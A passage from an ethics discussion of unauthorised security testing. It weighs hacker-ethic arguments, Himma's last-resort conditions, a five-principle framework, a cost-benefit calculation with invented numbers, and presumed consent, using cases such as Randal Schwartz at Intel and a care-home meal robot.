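Some hackers would deny that they need a special reason to enter a system. In *Hackers*, Levy (1984) described an unwritten code among early computer enthusiasts, which held that access to computers should be "unlimited and total" and that all information should be free. In *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, Denning reported that the hackers she studied were learners and explorers who wanted to help, and that many had very high standards of behaviour.

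Spafford replies that if information belonged to everyone, anyone could alter it as well as read it. Nobody could trust a bank balance or a medical record. Privacy would also disappear, and the applicants to McDonald's would have had no grounds to complain if someone had published their home addresses. Denning's finding is a good reason to treat hackers fairly after a break-in, but a person with high standards can still read other people's private information.

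The tradition is easier to defend when it encourages people to study their own machines, as Azdoufal and the Shark researcher did at first. Spafford, who teaches computer science, doubts that people learn much by browsing through other people's systems, and compares it to stealing cars to learn mechanical engineering. His view seems too sweeping, since intruders do learn how real systems fail, but Azdoufal probably learned little from his hundred-thousandth message that he had not learned from the first few.

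Some hackers also say they break in to protect the public from companies and governments that misuse personal data. Spafford thinks these break-ins make organisations more secretive and lead to harsher laws. They may also be unnecessary. For example, the Alias team could tell what data Hookii's lawnmower collected by examining the mower itself.

### Conditions for going in

People who defend some unauthorised tests usually add conditions. Himma's rule requires that a test be a last resort and intrude as little as possible, and Portugal's law requires testers to report promptly and delete any data.

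Breaking in without permission is a last resort only if the tester has tried using his own equipment, looking for volunteers and asking the vendor, or has good reason to think these would fail. How long he should wait depends on the danger. A flaw that lets an attacker drive a lawnmower into a child is more urgent than one that lets him see how often someone cleans the kitchen.

The least-intrusion condition requires the hacker to stop once he has enough evidence of the flaw. Himma says a person who is justified in entering an innocent party's computer still does wrong if he opens files he doesn't need.

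Keeping no data is difficult because testers may need evidence if the vendor denies the flaw. They can use a volunteer's data as proof. If they have already seen a stranger's record, they can note its number and the time they opened it instead of keeping a copy, so that the vendor can find the access in its logs.

Someone who finds a flaw should report it the same day if possible, since a criminal may find it at any time. Carroll and Curry did this well, even though they had to search for someone to tell.

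A tester could meet most of these conditions and still have no good reason to break in. He might enter a different company's server every morning, open one record, delete his copy and report the flaw by lunchtime. Though careful and prompt, he would still be acting like Spafford's neighbour who tries all the doors. The conditions limit what a tester may do during a justified break-in, but he still needs evidence of a serious danger to justify breaking in at all.

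### Five principles that conflict

In *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021) offer a more systematic way to compare these considerations. They think general moral theories are too abstract to guide someone through a practical security problem, and that people disagree too much about which theory is right, so they adapt five principles from medical ethics and AI ethics. The table applies these principles to Carroll and Curry's test of the McDonald's hiring site.

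| Principle | What it requires of security work | Carroll and Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Benefit people and improve their lives | The vendor repaired a flaw that exposed job applicants |
| Non-maleficence | Do not intentionally harm people | They saw a few applicants' details but apparently did not misuse them |
| Autonomy | Let people make informed decisions about how technology affects them | Neither the applicants nor the vendor had agreed |
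| Justice | Be fair, and protect people's rights | They infringed the vendor's property rights while helping to protect the applicants' data |
| Explicability | Be open, and make clear who is responsible | They published an account under their own names |

Formosa and colleagues think privacy falls under all five principles, so they don't make it a separate one. Losing privacy, for instance, can harm a person and take away her control over her own life.

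They rank no principle above the others, but let the weight of each depend on the circumstances. Their main example of a conflict between principles is the case of Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel who ran a password-guessing program without permission. He cracked 48 of the 600 passwords he tried, including a vice president's. Another employee reported him before he presented his results to senior management. He was convicted of three felonies in 1994, and a court set the convictions aside in 2007.

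Formosa and colleagues have little doubt that Schwartz wanted to help Intel. His test served beneficence, but it disregarded the company's autonomy and property rights, and he told too few people what he was doing. He could have avoided the conflict by asking a manager first. Finisterre's case is harder because he asked Unitree to let him demonstrate a flaw and was refused.

Bug bounties have been discussed as encouragement for unauthorised testing. But if a bounty's rules permit the test, the tester respects the company's autonomy, which removes one of the main conflicts.

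Two people can apply all five principles to the same break-in and reach opposite conclusions. Formosa and colleagues accept this because they aim to train professionals to notice ethical conflicts, and they leave many of those conflicts unresolved. The framework works well as a checklist that would stop a tester from thinking only about the good he might do, but he would still have to decide how much good is enough. Himma's rule is more helpful here because it requires the benefit to be significantly greater than the interest the tester infringes, and it forbids the infringement if there is another way to achieve the benefit.

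Happe and colleagues extend the five principles to AI agents, which make explicability harder to satisfy because responsibility is spread among the people who build, supply and run them.

### Putting numbers on a break-in

A simple calculation can show what a tester has to assume to justify a break-in by its results. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose 10,000 homes have the same camera robot, and a flaw in the vendor's server exposes all of them. There is a 10 per cent chance that a criminal will exploit the flaw before the vendor finds it. If that happens, the average household suffers $500 of harm, including fraud and distress. The expected harm is 0.10 × 10,000 × $500 = $500,000.

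A tester could enter the server, collect a map from every robot to prove the flaw, and report it the same day. The vendor would repair it at once, before any criminal could use it. The loss of privacy comes to $4 per home, or $40,000 in total. The vendor also spends $60,000 checking what the tester did. The test therefore costs $100,000 and prevents an expected $500,000 of harm.

The verdict changes if a criminal is less likely to find the flaw.

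| Chance that a criminal finds it first | Expected harm without the test | Harm of the test | Lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Test |
| 5% | $250,000 | $100,000 | Test |
| 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | Equal |
| 1% | $50,000 | $100,000 | No test |

The tester almost never knows this chance, and he can easily convince himself that it is high. Cheap AI agents may well be raising it, but they also make it easier for more testers to break in. If six people break in before the vendor repairs the flaw, and each causes as much harm as the first, the tests cost $600,000. That is more than the danger they were meant to prevent, even though each tester's own calculation was correct.

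The table also compares the break-in only with doing nothing. Suppose the tester instead reports the flaw he found in his own robot, and the vendor is 90 per cent likely to believe him and repair it at once. The criminal's chance falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, leaving $50,000 of expected harm, half the cost of the break-in. If the vendor is only 50 per cent likely to believe him, the expected harm is $250,000 and the break-in looks better. But he could then test a volunteer's robot, which might convince the vendor without harming strangers. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has reason to treat a break-in as a last resort.

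The calculation leaves out consent. Each household loses $4 and avoids an expected loss of $50, so most owners might accept the trade, but the tester never asked them. The $4 is also an average, and losses vary widely. A woman hiding from a violent former partner, for example, could be harmed far more by a list that includes her robot's approximate location.

Weighing total benefits against total harms also leaves out who bears the risk. The households and the vendor bear all the harm from the test, while the tester may receive a bounty or publicity. The benefits of the Jeep test probably outweighed its harms, since a recall soon followed and nobody was hurt, but the drivers on the overpass had not agreed to share the risk.

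### When owner, vendor and bystander disagree

Suppose a care home owns a robot that delivers meals. The manager wants to know whether an intruder could drive it into someone, but the vendor forbids all testing. Joan, a resident, doesn't want to be near the robot during a test.

The manager can permit a test of the robot, the vendor can permit access to its servers, and Joan, a resident, can agree to be in the robot's way. Because each of them can give permission only for certain things, their answers shouldn't be counted as votes. Joan's refusal matters most, because she could be injured and can't easily protect herself. The tester could not use her as an obstacle even if the manager, the vendor and every other resident were in favour.

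Even after she refuses, the tester can run the test in a locked room with a dummy, which gives her much less reason to object. Leaving aside any contract the manager has signed, the vendor's ban should not prevent this either, because the robot belongs to the care home and the test doesn't involve the vendor's other customers.

The vendor has a stronger case for refusing if the tester wants to enter its server. The vendor may know that a test could interrupt robots in other care homes, and the tester, who can't see those robots, should take this seriously. If the vendor only wants to avoid bad publicity, its refusal deserves less weight. The tester should ask for the reason. If the vendor won't give one, a limited test on the care home's own account is easier to justify.

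The same approach helps with Ruth's flat. She can examine her robot even if a flatmate thinks it is a waste of time. If the flatmate objects to being filmed, Ruth can cover the camera or wait until he goes out.

### Can a tester presume consent?

Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that the patients would agree if they could. A tester might make the same assumption about the owners of 10,000 robots, who can't give their views on a flaw they have never heard of but would presumably want it fixed.

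Himma instead argues that the woman in his example may cross the absent neighbour's land, even though there is no reason to think he has consented, because a child's life matters far more than the neighbour's right to keep people off it. This is also a more honest defence for a tester, who can say that he has to infringe people's rights to prevent something much worse, without claiming to know what they would have wanted.

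Macnish and van der Ham note that ethicists disagree about why researchers need informed consent. Some base the requirement on people's right to run their own lives, and others on protecting them from harm. If consent is only meant to prevent harm, a tester can perhaps presume it for a harmless look at a serial number. But if people have a right to decide for themselves, guessing their answer, even correctly, is a poor substitute for asking them.

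The comparison with a doctor also fails in most of these cases. The doctor can't wake the patient, but a tester can usually find a few people to ask. The doctor also treats only one person, who takes the risk and gets the benefit. If 95 per cent of 10,000 owners would agree to a test, 500 would not, and the tester has no way to leave them out. Presumed consent therefore gets weaker as the number of people grows, yet testers usually rely on it when there are too many people to ask.

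The argument that the people affected would have consented is most plausible when the intrusion is very small, the danger is serious and there is no time to ask. Even then, the tester should have no particular reason to expect a refusal. The researchers who measured censorship through strangers' browsers had such a reason, since most people at risk from their governments would probably have said no.

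Someone should also tell the affected people about the break-in afterwards, as a hospital tells a patient who wakes up after emergency treatment. The vendor can usually contact them even if the tester has rightly deleted their details. Telling them would give them a chance to protect themselves, and their response would show whether the tester had guessed correctly that they would consent.
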